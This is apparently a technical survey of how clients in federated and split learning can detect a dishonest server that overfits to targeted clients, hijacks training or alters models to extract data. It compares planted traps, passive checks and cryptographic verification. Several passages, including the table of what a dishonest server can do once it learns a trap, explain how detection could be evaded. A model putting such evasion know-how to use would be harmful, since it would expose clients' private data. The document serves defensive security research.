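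A server can also exclude a client that has set no trap. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran several detectors on CIFAR-10 with no attackers. FLAME accepted only 57% of the honest clients, while their own method, SafeFL-CL, accepted all. SafeFL-CL generates artificial data from the history of global models, measures each client's loss on that data, and keeps the largest group of clients with similar losses. A client with six wrong labels among 1,000 images would probably stay in that group, but this is a guess. The default setting in the experiments with attackers was 30% malicious clients, which is very different from one client with a mild trap.

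Dou and colleagues exclude a flagged client for only one round, because attackers may behave well in some rounds and permanent removal could shut out honest clients. Under that policy, a client flagged for setting a trap loses one contribution and one test. Testing would be much riskier in a federation that expelled flagged clients permanently.

Excluding clients also changes what the remaining clients measure. SafeFL-ML, another version of Dou and colleagues' method, rejects about half of the clients in every round. With 20 clients, this roughly doubles each remaining client's share, from 0.05 to 0.10, which equals the fingerprint threshold in the earlier example. A client therefore has to know the server's aggregation rule before it sets a threshold.

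### What a dishonest server must not know

A server trying to continue an attack has no reason to exclude the client it is targeting. It gains more by learning enough about the trap to avoid triggering an alarm.

| What the server learns | What it can then do |
|---|---|
| The flipped samples, or their class | Correct the model's answers for that class and leave the rest of the manipulation in place |
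| The trigger and its target label | Train away the model's response to the trigger |
| The fingerprint | Subtract it from the returned model |
| The threshold | Keep the client's share just below the level that raises an alarm |
| The rounds in which the client tests | Aggregate honestly in those rounds only |

The method can't be secret, because El Mestari and colleagues have published it along with their code. Secrecy has to come from the client's random choices, and in label flipping as published, only the choice of samples is random. The rule fixes both the class to mislabel (the client's rarest) and the false label (the next class in the numbering), so a server that can estimate which class is rarest can work out what to correct. If the client instead picked both classes at random, ten classes would give 90 possible pairs, but the trap would sometimes fall on a common class and mislabel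 more data.

If several clients share a trigger, any of them can leak it, and the orchestrator may control one of them. A fingerprint generated from a private key is safer, because the client never has to share the key.

Clients also can't keep a trap secret if the server controls their software. Erdoğan and colleagues consider an app developer who runs the server and also writes the app on users' phones. The users can't change how the app handles their data, so they can't run SplitGuard themselves. The phone's operating system would have to provide it, and someone would have to make developers use the system's training tools. Phone users in federated learning face the same problem with any of the traps, but a hospital that runs its own training code doesn't.

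*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a server that adapts to SplitGuard can deceive it. The same risk applies to any trap whose presence the server can infer, because a good result then shows only how the server behaves when it believes a client is testing it. An alarm loses less of its value as evidence, because a dishonest server that knew about the trap would have tried to avoid triggering it.

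### Visibility against strength

A smaller trap is harder for the server to notice, but it is also a weaker test. In SplitGuard, the client sets the trap's size by choosing how many labels to randomise in each fake batch. If it randomises all the labels in a batch of 64, an accurate model suddenly gets most of them wrong, and a server that sees the labels will almost certainly notice.

Erdoğan and colleagues suggest randomising only 4 of the 64 labels in a batch. On MNIST, where the model is about 98% accurate after one pass over the data, this lowers its expected accuracy on the batch to about 92%. SplitGuard scores were still very close to 1 when the server was honest.

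This makes the trap harder to notice, but the server could still detect it. At 98% accuracy, the model makes one or two errors in an ordinary batch and about five in a fake one. Fewer than one in a hundred ordinary batches would have that many errors, so the fake ones would stand out over a long training run.

The trap is much harder to notice when the model is inaccurate. If the model is right half the time, four random labels lower its expected accuracy from 50% to 47%. That adds about two errors to a batch that already has around 32, while the number of errors in ordinary batches typically varies by about four. For the same reason, though, the client learns little from the server's reply. Erdoğan and colleagues left the smaller numbers of random labels out of their CIFAR results because they serve no purpose at that accuracy.

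They measured detection and false-alarm rates only on batches in which every label was random, so the error rates of the less visible version are unknown. They also strongly recommend that the client keep its labels and compute the loss itself, so that the server can't see the model's accuracy.

### Making traps harder to find

One possible defence is to hide which client is testing. Qin and colleagues try to do this with secure aggregation and a secret schedule, although the verifier's public verdict can reveal which client it is. In El Mestari and colleagues' setting, the server reads every update and can identify its sender, so a tester can't be anonymous.

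A client can still keep the server from predicting its tests by deciding at random in each round whether to run one. But if the chance of testing is 10% per round, there is a 35% chance that the client runs no test during an attack lasting ten rounds. A client that leaves immediately after an alarm also reveals when it was testing, which could help the server avoid the remaining clients' traps.

El Mestari and colleagues expect that varying the threshold between clients will make it difficult for the orchestrator to remove every detection signal. Suppose each client uses a fingerprint with a target strength of 1 and picks a secret threshold at random between 0.1 and 0.5. If the orchestrator targets four clients, each gets a share of 0.25, which has a 37.5% chance of exceeding a given client's threshold. The chance that at least one of the four raises an alarm is 85%, assuming negligible noise.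 But the others may not find out, because clients in this threat model can't communicate. Clients with low thresholds will also have more false alarms in honest rounds.

El Mestari and colleagues also plan to study "steganographic" fingerprints, which would stay within the natural variation of ordinary updates. These are meant to get past robust aggregation, though a weak fingerprint may already do so, as the example with a length of 0.0095 suggests. It is harder to hide a fingerprint from a dishonest server that keeps a client's past updates, because a vector that recurs in every update becomes easier to separate from ordinary training over time. The researchers haven't tested varied thresholds or steganographic fingerprints.

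### What an alarm proves to anyone else

El Mestari and colleagues let the client decide what to do after an alarm, but mention leaving the federation or alerting others. A client can leave on suspicion alone, but to convince a regulator or the other participants, it needs evidence they can check. A trap on its own provides very little.

*The client could have invented the trap after receiving the returned model.* It can search for images that the model happens to misclassify and claim to have planted those labels. It can also construct a vector that matches the model's weights and call it a fingerprint.

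In a single-target attack under plain averaging, the server returns an exact copy of the model the client sent. Any client can therefore produce such a file from its own training and accuse an honest server of sending it.

The client could have made the trap stronger than it declared. With 20 equal clients, a fingerprint 20 times the declared strength gives a reading of 1 after honest averaging, the same reading that a fingerprint of the declared strength would give in a single-target attack.

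The trap looks like an attack. To explain why it raised an alarm, the client has to admit that it deliberately altered its update. If the client flipped labels or used a trigger, the server can reply that it caught the client poisoning the model. A client that had also lowered its learning rate to get past a filter would look even more like an attacker.

A high reading may also have an innocent explanation. If the server's rules allow it to exclude suspicious updates, it may just have excluded many other clients in that round.

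### What a client could commit to beforehand

A cryptographic commitment would remove some of these doubts. Before the round, the client adds a long random number to its trap, puts both through a hash function, and gives the short output to a third party that records the time. The output reveals nothing about the trap, but the client can later publish the trap and the number so that anyone can check that they produce the same output. El Mestari and colleagues don't propose this, so it is reasoning and not a tested protocol.

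Without the random number, a server could hash all 90 possible pairs of classes and find the one that matches.

The commitment would have to cover:

- the trap itself, meaning the samples and false labels, the trigger, or the key for the fingerprint;
- the round, the threshold and the rule for raising an alarm;
- the exact update the client sends, so that an auditor can measure how strong the trap really was.

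The server would also have to sign each model it returns, together with the round number and the recipient's name. A digital signature is a code that only the server can produce and anyone can check, so a client couldn't pass off its own file as the server's.

The client must also open its commitments for the rounds without an alarm. Otherwise, it could run many tests, wait for a false alarm and present that one as its only test. If the server can see the record of commitments, a client that submits one only before a test would warn the server to send an unmanipulated model in that round. Every client should therefore submit a commitment in every round, usually one containing only random text.

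A fingerprint suits this procedure better than the other traps because the client can reveal the key without showing anyone its data. A hospital that used label flipping would have to show an auditor the mislabelled scans. With any trap, though, the auditor needs the client's update to check the trap's strength, and the update can leak private data, so the client would have to trust the auditor more than it trusts the orchestrator.

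A commitment can't prove good intentions, because an attacker could also register its poison as a test. The participants' contract could limit such tests in advance, for example to label flips in one class, at a ratio of at most 10%, in no more than one round in ten. The contract should also require the server to state its aggregation rule and record which updates it excluded. An auditor who receives an alarm could then check the record to see whether exclusions explain it, and ask other clients for the signed models they received in the same round.

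## What can a client detect without planting anything?

Planting a signal can harm the shared model, get an honest client excluded and look like an attack afterwards. A client that only examines what it receives avoids these problems, and the server can't notice the check. Such passive checks work well when the server has rewritten the model for its own purposes, but much less well against targeted overfitting, because the server then returns an ordinary average of too few clients.

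### Distance from the client's own model

The simplest check is to measure how far the returned model is from the one the client sent. Under plain averaging, a distance of exactly zero exposes a single-target attack. A group-target attack changes the distance much less. Suppose *N* clients hold equal amounts of data and their updates scatter independently around a common value, with a typical spread of σ. The typical distance between one client's update and the average is then

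$$\sigma\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{N}}$$

With seven clients, this distance is 0.93σ. If the orchestrator averages only three of them, it falls 12% to 0.82σ. The client can't recognise that change because it doesn't know σ, which depends on how unusual its data is and usually shrinks as training converges. The distance can even grow under an attack. In the three-client example from the start, client A sent 0.90, and the group attack returned 0.525, which is farther from 0.90 than the honest 0.57.

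An adaptive optimiser on the server makes the distance harder still to interpret, because the server's step depends on averages it has stored from earlier rounds. Suppose A's training always takes its single weight to 0.90, and the average of all three clients' trained models is always 0.57. With FedAdam, the earlier settings and a starting weight of 0.50, the distances between the sent and returned weights are:

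| Round | Honest server | Single-target attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

The distances are identical in round 1. The attacked distance then nearly vanishes, but it grows again in round 4 because the stored averages carry the weight past 0.90. A client that could see both columns would spot the attack by round 3. El Mestari and colleagues' claim that distance checks fail completely here is therefore a little too strong. In practice, though, a client sees only one column and has no basis for a threshold.

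### Accuracy on private data

SplitGuard suggests that clients in federated learning can rely on checking their model's accuracy. But this check can miss targeted overfitting, because the attacked model may score even higher than an unattacked one.

Suppose 90% of a hospital's scans are healthy and 10% show a disease. An attacked model, trained on this hospital's data alone, classifies 98% of the healthy scans and 40% of the diseased ones correctly. For an honest global model, the figures are 88% and 85%. On the hospital's own mix of scans, the attacked model scores 92.2% and the honest one 87.7%. Testing on scans kept out of training doesn't reveal the attack, because those scans have the same mix.

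The hospital could instead average the accuracy over the two classes, which gives 69% for the attacked model and 86.5% for the honest one. But if only ten of the held-out scans show the disease, the 40% accuracy on those scans could easily come out as 20% or 60%.

A client can also run a membership inference attack on the returned model, using its own records. It knows which records it trained on and can hold back similar ones for comparison. If the attack tells the two sets apart too well, averaging may not have diluted the client's influence. But on some data, such as PATHMNIST in the experiments by El Mestari and colleagues, the attack works fairly well even under honest aggregation. A client would therefore need a threshold for its own data and model, and nobody has measured how often such a test would be wrong.

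### Models altered to expose data

In a gradient inversion attack, the server tries to reconstruct training examples from a client's update. An update normally combines the effects of many examples, which makes each one harder to recover. An active attacker alters the model's parameters before sending it out, so that when the client trains as usual, its update reveals more about individual examples.

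Some of these attacks add layers to the model. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) points out that this usually fails even if the client takes no precautions. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common machine-learning libraries, either report an error or ignore parameters for layers that the client's model doesn't have. Other attacks keep the structure and change only the weights. *Handcrafted* attacks set the weights by fixed rules, which tend to leave visible patterns. *Learned* attacks train the whole model for the attacker's purpose, so the weights look more natural.

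Wang and Li argue that even learned attacks are limited in practice. Their main example is SEER, which trains the global model together with a secret decoder that stays on the server. They make two arguments:

- SEER depends on batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each example using statistics from the whole batch. Without this link between examples, an attacker's chance of singling out exactly one example from a large batch is about 37%. With it, SEER succeeds more than 90% of the time, even with batches of 512. Wang and Li say that modern models have largely replaced these layers and that they often work badly in federated learning.
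- Clients usually take many training steps before replying. Each step moves the weights towards the real task and away from the attacker's settings. According to Wang and Li, SEER loses much of its effect after as few as five rounds of single-step training.

Neither argument holds for every client. ResNet-18, which El Mestari and colleagues used for most of their datasets, normally contains batch normalisation. A client with 64 images and a batch size of 64 takes only one training step per pass over its data, so clients with little data overwrite the attacker's settings more slowly than clients with more.

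### A short trial before training

Wang and Li also propose a check that the client runs before normal training. The client takes five training steps on 128 randomly chosen examples and sends nothing to the server. After each step, it records the mean, spread and largest absolute value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually alter, such as the first and last fully connected layers. For batch normalisation layers, it records the outputs instead.

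The client then compares each new value *x* with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values recorded so far:

$$Z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A large *Z* in any monitored layer suggests that training is moving the model away from an unnatural starting point, so the client skips the round.

The scores can be very large, because a statistic that has barely moved has a tiny standard deviation. If the first three values are 0.5000, 0.5001 and 0.5002 and the next is 0.51, *Z* is about 120, although the value has changed by only 2%. The rule of thumb that a score above 3 is unusual would therefore flag almost any model.

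The trial took 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, but there is little evidence that the method works. Wang and Li show its scores for only one attack, a handcrafted one on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100, and for one unmanipulated ResNet-18 trained centrally. In the attacked model, the mean of the final layer's biases scored about 97.5 billion, while no score in the unmanipulated run reached 4,000. But the spread of that layer's weights scored only 2,160, which would not have stood out.

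Wang and Li report no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and they give no scores for SEER, the attack that ordinary inspection is most likely to miss. Their results show only that the check can recognise one conspicuous manipulation, although they describe it as general-purpose.

### Comparing the model with the last one the client trained

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, provide much more evidence. They tested two handcrafted attacks and two learned ones, SEER and Geminio. Geminio lets the attacker describe the wanted data in words, such as "human faces". The client runs three checks:

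| Check | What the client examines | Signs of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each fully connected layer of the received model | Nearly identical or redundant neurons, unusually repetitive weights, or evenly ordered biases |
| Loss | The error on each of its own examples, under the received model and under its last trained model | Extreme errors, many outliers or much greater variation |
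| Gradients | The length of each example's gradient under the same two models | Much shorter or much more uniform gradients |

The weight check catches handcrafted attacks because they make many neurons compute the same thing, which normal training rarely does. The other two checks catch learned attacks, but they need a copy of the client's last trained model. Among the learned attacks, Geminio raises the error on the examples it looks for, and SEER suppresses the gradients. The manipulated models in both attacks also had much lower accuracy on the client's data, so the ordinary accuracy check works against them.

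Carletti and colleagues simulated 22 combinations of attack, dataset and federation size, ten times each. The simulations had either 10 clients over 200 rounds or 100 clients over 100 rounds, and the data was non-IID, with a Dirichlet α of 0.3. A fifth of the clients were victims with small datasets. The server attacked in only a few rounds, spread from the second to the last.

The checks detected every attack in all 22 combinations. With 100 clients, they flagged at most 0.9% of honest rounds. With ten clients, they flagged at most 7.3% in nine of the eleven combinations, but 24.3% and 33.9% in the other two. Stricter requirements for an alarm reduced these two rates to 3.7% and 4.1%, while detection stayed close to 100%. At 4.1%, a client would still refuse to train in about eight of every 200 honest rounds.

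Most of the false alarms came from the loss check, and the comparison it makes may explain them. A client with 64 images can nearly memorise them, so an honest average looks much worse than the client's own model. The check raises an alarm if at least two of these four signs appear:

- The largest error is above 10 and has grown more than tenfold.
- More than 10% of the examples have errors over three standard deviations above the old mean.
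- The 95th percentile of the errors has more than tripled.
- The errors' standard deviation, divided by their mean, has grown by more than half.

If an honest average increases the 95th percentile from 0.2 to 2.0 and makes 40% of the examples outliers by the old standard, the client raises a false alarm. The stricter setting requires more than 50% outliers, so only the percentile increase counts as a sign and the client continues.

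Because of the same comparison, the check cannot detect targeted overfitting. In a single-target attack under plain averaging, the model the client receives is identical to the one it last trained. No error has grown and no gradient has shrunk, so the loss and gradient checks pass, whereas an honest average might have triggered an alarm.

Clients that take part only occasionally compare the new global model with an older one, which could cause more false alarms. Carletti and colleagues tested this for the learned attacks by selecting 30% of clients per round. The AUC, here the chance that an attacked round looks more suspicious than an honest one, was between 0.989 and 0.999.

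The client also needs time to run its data through two models. On a data-centre graphics card, the loss check took 1.4 seconds for ResNet-18 and 3.1 seconds for ResNet-34, and the gradient check took longer. Both checks take longer with more data.

### Are these attacks a serious threat?

The two studies agree that clients can detect known attacks, but they disagree about whether clients need to. Wang and Li conclude that the attacks pose no serious threat to practical systems and that detection may not be strictly necessary. Carletti and colleagues treat detection as a necessary defence. They describe Wang and Li's study as mainly a theoretical analysis of SEER, and object that the study's check monitors a fixed list of layers.

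The experiments can't settle this disagreement. Carletti and colleagues tested each attack with its original model and training method, which shows whether clients can detect the attack under conditions that suit it. They measured detection, not how much data the server recovered, so they didn't test Wang and Li's claim that ordinary local training would defeat the attacks.

Newer research on attacks still assumes conditions that favour the attacker. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that clients apply the received parameters without verification and send an update based on a single training step. A client that checks its model violates the first assumption, and Wang and Li's second argument applies to the single-step assumption.

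Detection may also get harder once attackers know about the checks. The four attacks that Carletti and colleagues tested were older than the checks, so they weren't designed to evade them. A new attack could try to keep the errors and gradients close to those of the previous model. Carletti and colleagues expect future attackers to face this problem, but it is not yet known whether they can solve it and still recover data.

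### Comparing gradients in split learning

In split learning, the client can examine the gradients that the server returns for its ordinary batches. Fu and colleagues, who showed that a server can deceive SplitGuard, proposed a passive replacement called Gradients Scrutinizer, which compares these gradients. When the server is honestly training a classifier, the gradients for two pictures of dogs tend to be more similar than those for a dog and a cat. A server that has hijacked training ignores the labels, so its gradients are about equally similar whether or not two examples share a label.

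The client measures the similarity of two gradients by their cosine. Suppose it receives the gradients (3, 1) and (4, 1) for two dogs and (1, 3) for a cat. The dogs' gradients have a cosine of 0.997 with each other, and the cat's gradient has cosines of 0.60 and 0.54 with them. The gap between the average cosine for same-label pairs and the average for different-label pairs is 0.43.

The client combines this gap, *G*, with two other measures. The fitting error, *E*, measures how much the average similarities jump around a smooth curve from step to step, because hijacked training tends to be less stable. The overlap, *V*, is the share of the combined range of similarities that the same-label and different-label pairs have in common, after the client has removed outliers. With Fu and colleagues' settings, the score is

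$$DS = \sigma\Big(6\,\big[\,G^{0.8}\cdot \hat E\cdot \hat V - 0.8\,\big]\Big)$$

$$\hat E = -\ln(9E + e^{-3}), \qquad \hat V = -\ln(0.1V + e^{-1})$$

Here σ is the same squashing function as in SplitGuard. A score below 0.49 counts as a sign of hijacking.

| | *G* | *E* | *V* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative honest server | 0.43 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Illustrative hijacking server | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

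The client starts scoring at step 50 and bases each decision on ten steps, so it can first decide at step 59. Fu and colleagues report that the client detected feature-space hijacking at this first decision on all four of their main datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). On CIFAR-10, the images the attack had reconstructed by then had a structural similarity of 0.086 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Without detection, the similarity reached 0.701.

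They also tested four attacks by a server that knows the method. In one, the server sent a mixture of gradients that was 80% honest. On MNIST and CelebA, this server looked honest at first, but the honest part of the mixture faded as the classifier learned, exposing the hijacking. In another, the server alternated between ten honest steps and ten hijacking steps, and the fitting error exposed it. The other two made the hijacking itself depend on the labels. The client detected all four before the server had recovered recognisable images.

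Gradients Scrutinizer needs no extra data and no knowledge of the server's layers, but it needs several examples of the same class in each batch. With ten equally common classes, about 200 of the 2,016 pairs in a batch of 64 share a label, compared with about 12 of the 120 pairs in a batch of 16. Fu and colleagues found noisier similarities and weaker detection with batches of 16, and their scores got worse on an uneven version of MNIST. They present the results mainly as curves and sample images and don't report false-alarm rates over many honest runs.

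### Looking for outliers

Erdoğan and colleagues do report such rates for SplitOut, which replaces the hand-tuned score with a standard method for finding outliers. Before training with the server, the client trains the whole network by itself on about 1% of its data. This takes seven to nine batches on the main datasets and gives the client a sample of honest gradients.

The client then compares each gradient from the server with that sample using the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is relative to its nearest neighbours. If the neighbours are typically 2 units from the points around them and the new gradient is 10 units away, its factor is about 5, while a normal point has a factor near 1. The client stops training if most of the last ten gradients are outliers.

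Erdoğan and colleagues ran each attack and the honest server 100 times on each dataset, covering the first pass over the data:

| Dataset | Three known attacks detected | Mixed attack detected | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 14% |

The three known attacks are feature-space hijacking, an attack that plants a backdoor in the client's layers, and an attack that deceives SplitGuard. In the mixed attack, the server averages the hijacking loss with the honest loss. The client detected the known attacks after about ten batches, as soon as it could decide. On CIFAR-100, SplitGuard's most cautious rule had a similar false-alarm rate of 11%, but it needed more than half a pass over the data.

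Training the detector on more data removed the false alarms on both CIFAR datasets but took more computation. The client also has to know the structure of the whole network, though not the server's weights. A client that used a smaller network than the server's still caught every feature-space hijacking attack, but it flagged 4% of honest runs on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100, even though it trained on 75% of its data.

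A hospital that uses split learning mainly to keep its records private has the computing power to do this. A company that uses split learning because its own hardware can't run a large language model couldn't train the whole model even for a few batches. Gradients Scrutinizer would suit that company better, if its batches contain enough repeated labels.

SplitOut could also raise false alarms later in training, because honest gradients change as the model improves and may no longer resemble the early sample. Repeating the local training from time to time might help, but Erdoğan and colleagues leave later epochs to future work.

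### Letting clients vote

Clients can also pool their judgements. In feedback schemes such as *BaFFLe* (2020), they test the global model on their private data and vote on whether to accept it, in order to find backdoors planted by malicious clients. *AntiFLipper* (2025) also enlists clients, but to defend against participants who flip labels. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it identified the malicious clients and kept the model's accuracy competitive. It might also flag a client that flips labels as a trap.

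Voting offers little protection from a dishonest orchestrator. If the orchestrator counts the votes, it can ignore them. Even if the count is honest, the orchestrator may have sent clients different models. The untargeted clients then approve the normal model they received, and the target approves a model that fits its own data very well.

### Which manipulations need a planted signal

A client might hope to measure its share of the average without planting anything, by looking for its own genuine update in the change that the server returns. The difficulty is that other clients' updates partly point the same way. If the client's share is *s* and the others' updates overlap with its own by a typical fraction *c*, the reading is

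$$s + (1-s)\,c$$

With 20 clients and an overlap of 0.7, an honest average gives a reading of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.72. If the orchestrator averages only two clients whose updates overlap by 0.3, the reading is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The honest server looks more suspicious than the dishonest one because its reading is higher. A random fingerprint solves this problem because the other clients' updates barely overlap with it.

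| Manipulation | What a passive check can see | Is a planted signal useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-target attack, plain averaging | An exact copy of the client's own model | Not needed |
| Single-target attack, adaptive optimiser | Distances with no clear threshold | Yes |
| Group-target attack or partial favouritism | Little that differs from an honest average | Yes, especially a fingerprint |
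| Omission of the client's update | Almost nothing in a large federation | Yes, if it is strong enough to survive averaging |
| Parameters altered for gradient inversion | Unnatural weights, errors or gradients | Unreliable |
| Hijacked split learning | Gradients that don't depend on the labels | Not needed for known attacks |

The table assumes that the client acts alone. The client can run the passive checks first, because they don't affect the shared model, and add a fingerprint in rounds where it wants to test its share. It should compare the received model with its saved copy before running the loss and gradient checks, because both checks would pass if the two models matched exactly.

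## When is cryptographic proof of the aggregation better than a trap?

A client can set a trap without the orchestrator's help, but a trap gives only statistical evidence. Clients can get firmer guarantees if the orchestrator agrees to run a cryptographic protocol. Secure aggregation hides each update and stops the orchestrator from averaging a small group of its choice. Verifiable aggregation lets clients check that the sum they receive is correct. For institutions that know each other's identities, using both protocols is usually better than using a trap, although a trap can still catch some attacks that the protocols miss.

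### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol for phones in which each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

In the three-client example from the start, A had a weight of 0.90 and 100 examples, B had 0.40 and 300, and C had 0.60 and 600. Each client multiplies its weight by its number of examples and adds its masks to the result. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so totals wrap around to stay between 0 and 999.

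| Client | Weight × examples | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | +412, +655 | 157 |
| B | 120 | −412, +238 | 946 |
| C | 360 | −655, −238 | 467 |

The server adds the three numbers to get 1,570, which wraps around to 570. Dividing by 1,000 examples gives 0.57, the honest average.

If the server adds only A's and B's numbers, it gets 103 instead of their true total of 210, because the masks they share with C remain. The same happens to every weight in the model, so a group-target attack would return random numbers. El Mestari and colleagues conclude that targeted overfitting isn't feasible under this kind of secure aggregation, so clients don't need to test for it.

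### Clients that drop out

That conclusion is too strong for protocols that tolerate dropouts. If C loses its connection after agreeing on masks, the masks it shares with A and B don't cancel and the round fails. To prevent this, each client in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol splits the key to its masks into shares and gives one to every other client. Reconstructing the key takes at least *t* shares, and a smaller number reveals nothing about it. If C drops out, the remaining clients send the server enough shares to remove C's masks.

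Each client also adds a personal mask, which the others help remove only if the client is still taking part. Without this mask, a server could pretend that C had dropped out, obtain the key to C's shared masks and read the update that C had sent.

The server can still falsely report which clients dropped out. With 20 clients and a threshold of *t* = 14, it can declare six clients missing and obtain the sum of the other 14. Bonawitz and colleagues guarantee only that the sum includes "at least a large fraction of the users".

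This leaves little room to favour particular clients, because each remaining client's weight rises only from 0.05 to 0.07. In the version of the protocol designed for dishonest servers, clients also sign the list of survivors before they release any secret shares, and an honest client signs only one list per round. To get two different sums in one round, the server would need 14 signatures on each of two lists, so at least eight of the 20 clients would have to sign both. Unless that many clients cooperate, the server can't run the second aggregation that targeted overfitting requires, but it can still leave clients out of the model that everyone receives.

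A low threshold removes this protection. With seven clients and *t* = 3, the server could carry out the group-target attack by showing one list to three targets and another to the other four clients. In *SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning between institutions, Korneev and Ramon (2024) note that threshold schemes are less secure but avoid repeating work after a client drops out.

### What secure aggregation doesn't check

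The masks don't stop the server from computing 570 correctly and then returning 600, or from sending clients different models at the start of a round. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such inconsistencies can weaken secure aggregation.

Suppose clients send their weight changes, and the server gives B and C a model so broken that training can't change it. B and C send changes of zero, so the sum is A's change alone, even though every mask cancelled. The server could then return A's own model to A, which makes the single-target attack possible again. The clients can prevent this by comparing hashes of the models they receive before they train.

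### Tags that add up

In verifiable aggregation, each client attaches a short tag to its update. The tags combine in the same way as the updates, so the combined tag matches only the correct sum. Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, add such tags to masked secure aggregation:

1. Before training, a trusted party generates public parameters and can then go offline. Each client creates a secret signing key and publishes the matching verification key on a public list.
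2. In each round, the client divides its update into columns. It masks the numbers and uses its secret key to compute a tag, called an authenticator, for each unmasked column.
3. The server adds up the masked updates, combines the tags and returns both results.
4. Each client checks the sum against the combined tag, using the verification keys of the clients that took part. If any column fails, the client rejects the round. Otherwise, it divides the sum by the number of clients.

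A server that changes the sum would need a matching tag, which it can't create without the clients' secret keys. This protection relies on a secure authenticator scheme, an honest setup and a public list that the server can't tamper with.

The check covers only the clients that the server lists as active, so a client should read that list. Without masks, a server could return client A's update and tag with a list that contains only A, and the check would pass. Bottoni and colleagues leave handling dropouts as an extension.

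For a model with one million weights, a client took 2.8 seconds to create its tags and about 10 milliseconds to check the result. The server combined the tags of 1,000 clients in about 15 milliseconds. These times come from a machine with 32 virtual processors and don't include the masking. With ten columns, the tags add about 2.8 kilobytes per client, even for a model with ten million weights.

The clients also have to round their weights. Keeping two decimal places reduced accuracy on the CIFAR data from 79% to 10%, but four decimal places caused no measurable loss.

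The proof covers the sum and not what the server does with it afterwards. If the federation uses FedAdam, the clients would have to apply the optimiser's step to the verified sum themselves and keep the optimiser's running averages from round to round.

### A check that depends on the server's answer

In *EIFL*, Liao, Li and Wang (2026) aim to fix a weakness in some earlier schemes, in which clients share a secret that the server must never learn. In one such scheme, VERSA, the secret is a vector.

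Suppose the clients' updates are (90, 20), (120, −30) and (360, 40), which add up to (570, 30), and the vector is (3, 7). Each client reports the inner product of its update with the vector, giving 410, 150 and 1,360. These total 1,920, which equals 3 × 570 + 7 × 30, so the sum passes the check. But a server that knows the vector can return (577, 27), which also gives 1,920.

In EIFL, the clients choose the vector only after the server answers, by feeding a hash of the answer into a random-number generator. If the server returns (577, 27), the vector changes, say to (5, 2). The clients' reports now total 2,910, but the false sum gives 2,939, which exposes the server. In the full protocol, masks hide the server's answer and the clients' reports. The clients remove the masks, so the server never sees the finished model.

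The protocol assumes that at least *t* clients stay online and that all clients follow the rules. It also needs a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output, and a generator whose output looks random.

Liao and colleagues probably overstate how hard it is for the server to cheat. They argue in their proof that the server would have to search through all possible models, but the check compares only one number. If that number can take 2³² values, about one false answer in four billion passes by chance. The server knows the honest masked sum, so it can test false answers privately until one passes. The number therefore needs a much larger range, such as the integers modulo a 128-bit prime, but Liao and colleagues don't specify one.

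Other verification schemes have had problems too. *Efficient Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Machine Learning* (2023) cites a paper written to fix issues in VeriFL, an earlier scheme.

Liao and colleagues timed models with up to 100,000 weights. At that size, with 100 clients, each client needed about 8.8 seconds of computation per round. Verification took only 0.12 seconds of this, and masking took almost all the rest. Verification data made up 7.8 of the more than 900 kilobytes per client.

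In separate tests, a network with 1.2 million weights lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on two datasets and 1.7 points on a third. It also needed 12 to 22 more rounds to converge. Liao and colleagues attribute both effects mainly to storing numbers in 16 bits.

ResNet-18 has about 110 times as many weights as the largest model timed. If masking time grows in proportion to the number of weights, masking would take about 3 minutes per round with 20 clients and 15 minutes with 100. The prototype ran on a single thread, so a better implementation could be much faster.

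### Encrypted updates

Under homomorphic encryption, the server can't read the updates, but El Mestari and colleagues point out that it can still choose which ones to add. It could return only client A's encrypted update, which A would decrypt to get its own model back. The server gains much less from this attack because it can't read the overfitted model, unless it colludes with someone who holds the decryption key. Since A can read the decrypted model, it can run any of the traps or compare the weights with its saved copy.

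Functional encryption gives the server a key that reveals only a chosen function of the encrypted updates, such as their sum. A key that works only for the full set of clients prevents the server from favouring a subset, while a key for arbitrary subsets allows this and may also expose individual updates. In the three-client example, the server could subtract the total for B and C, 480, from the full total of 570 to get A's 90.

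| Protection | Can the server favour a subset? | Can the client run a trap? |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, no dropout recovery | No, if all clients receive the same model | Yes, but it has little to detect |
| Masks with dropout recovery | Only a group of at least *t* clients | Yes, but the change in share may be too small to detect |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes, without seeing the result | Yes, after decrypting the model |
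| Functional encryption | Only if the key allows subsets | Yes, if the client can read the model |

If the model stays encrypted throughout, clients can't run any of these traps.

### How much faster is a trap?

Qin and colleagues compare their boosted trigger with LightVeriFL, a cryptographic scheme that uses homomorphic hashes (short codes that add up as the updates do) and commitments. The times are for one round:

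| Network | LightVeriFL | Boosted trigger | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 38.56 s | 0.39 s | 99 times |
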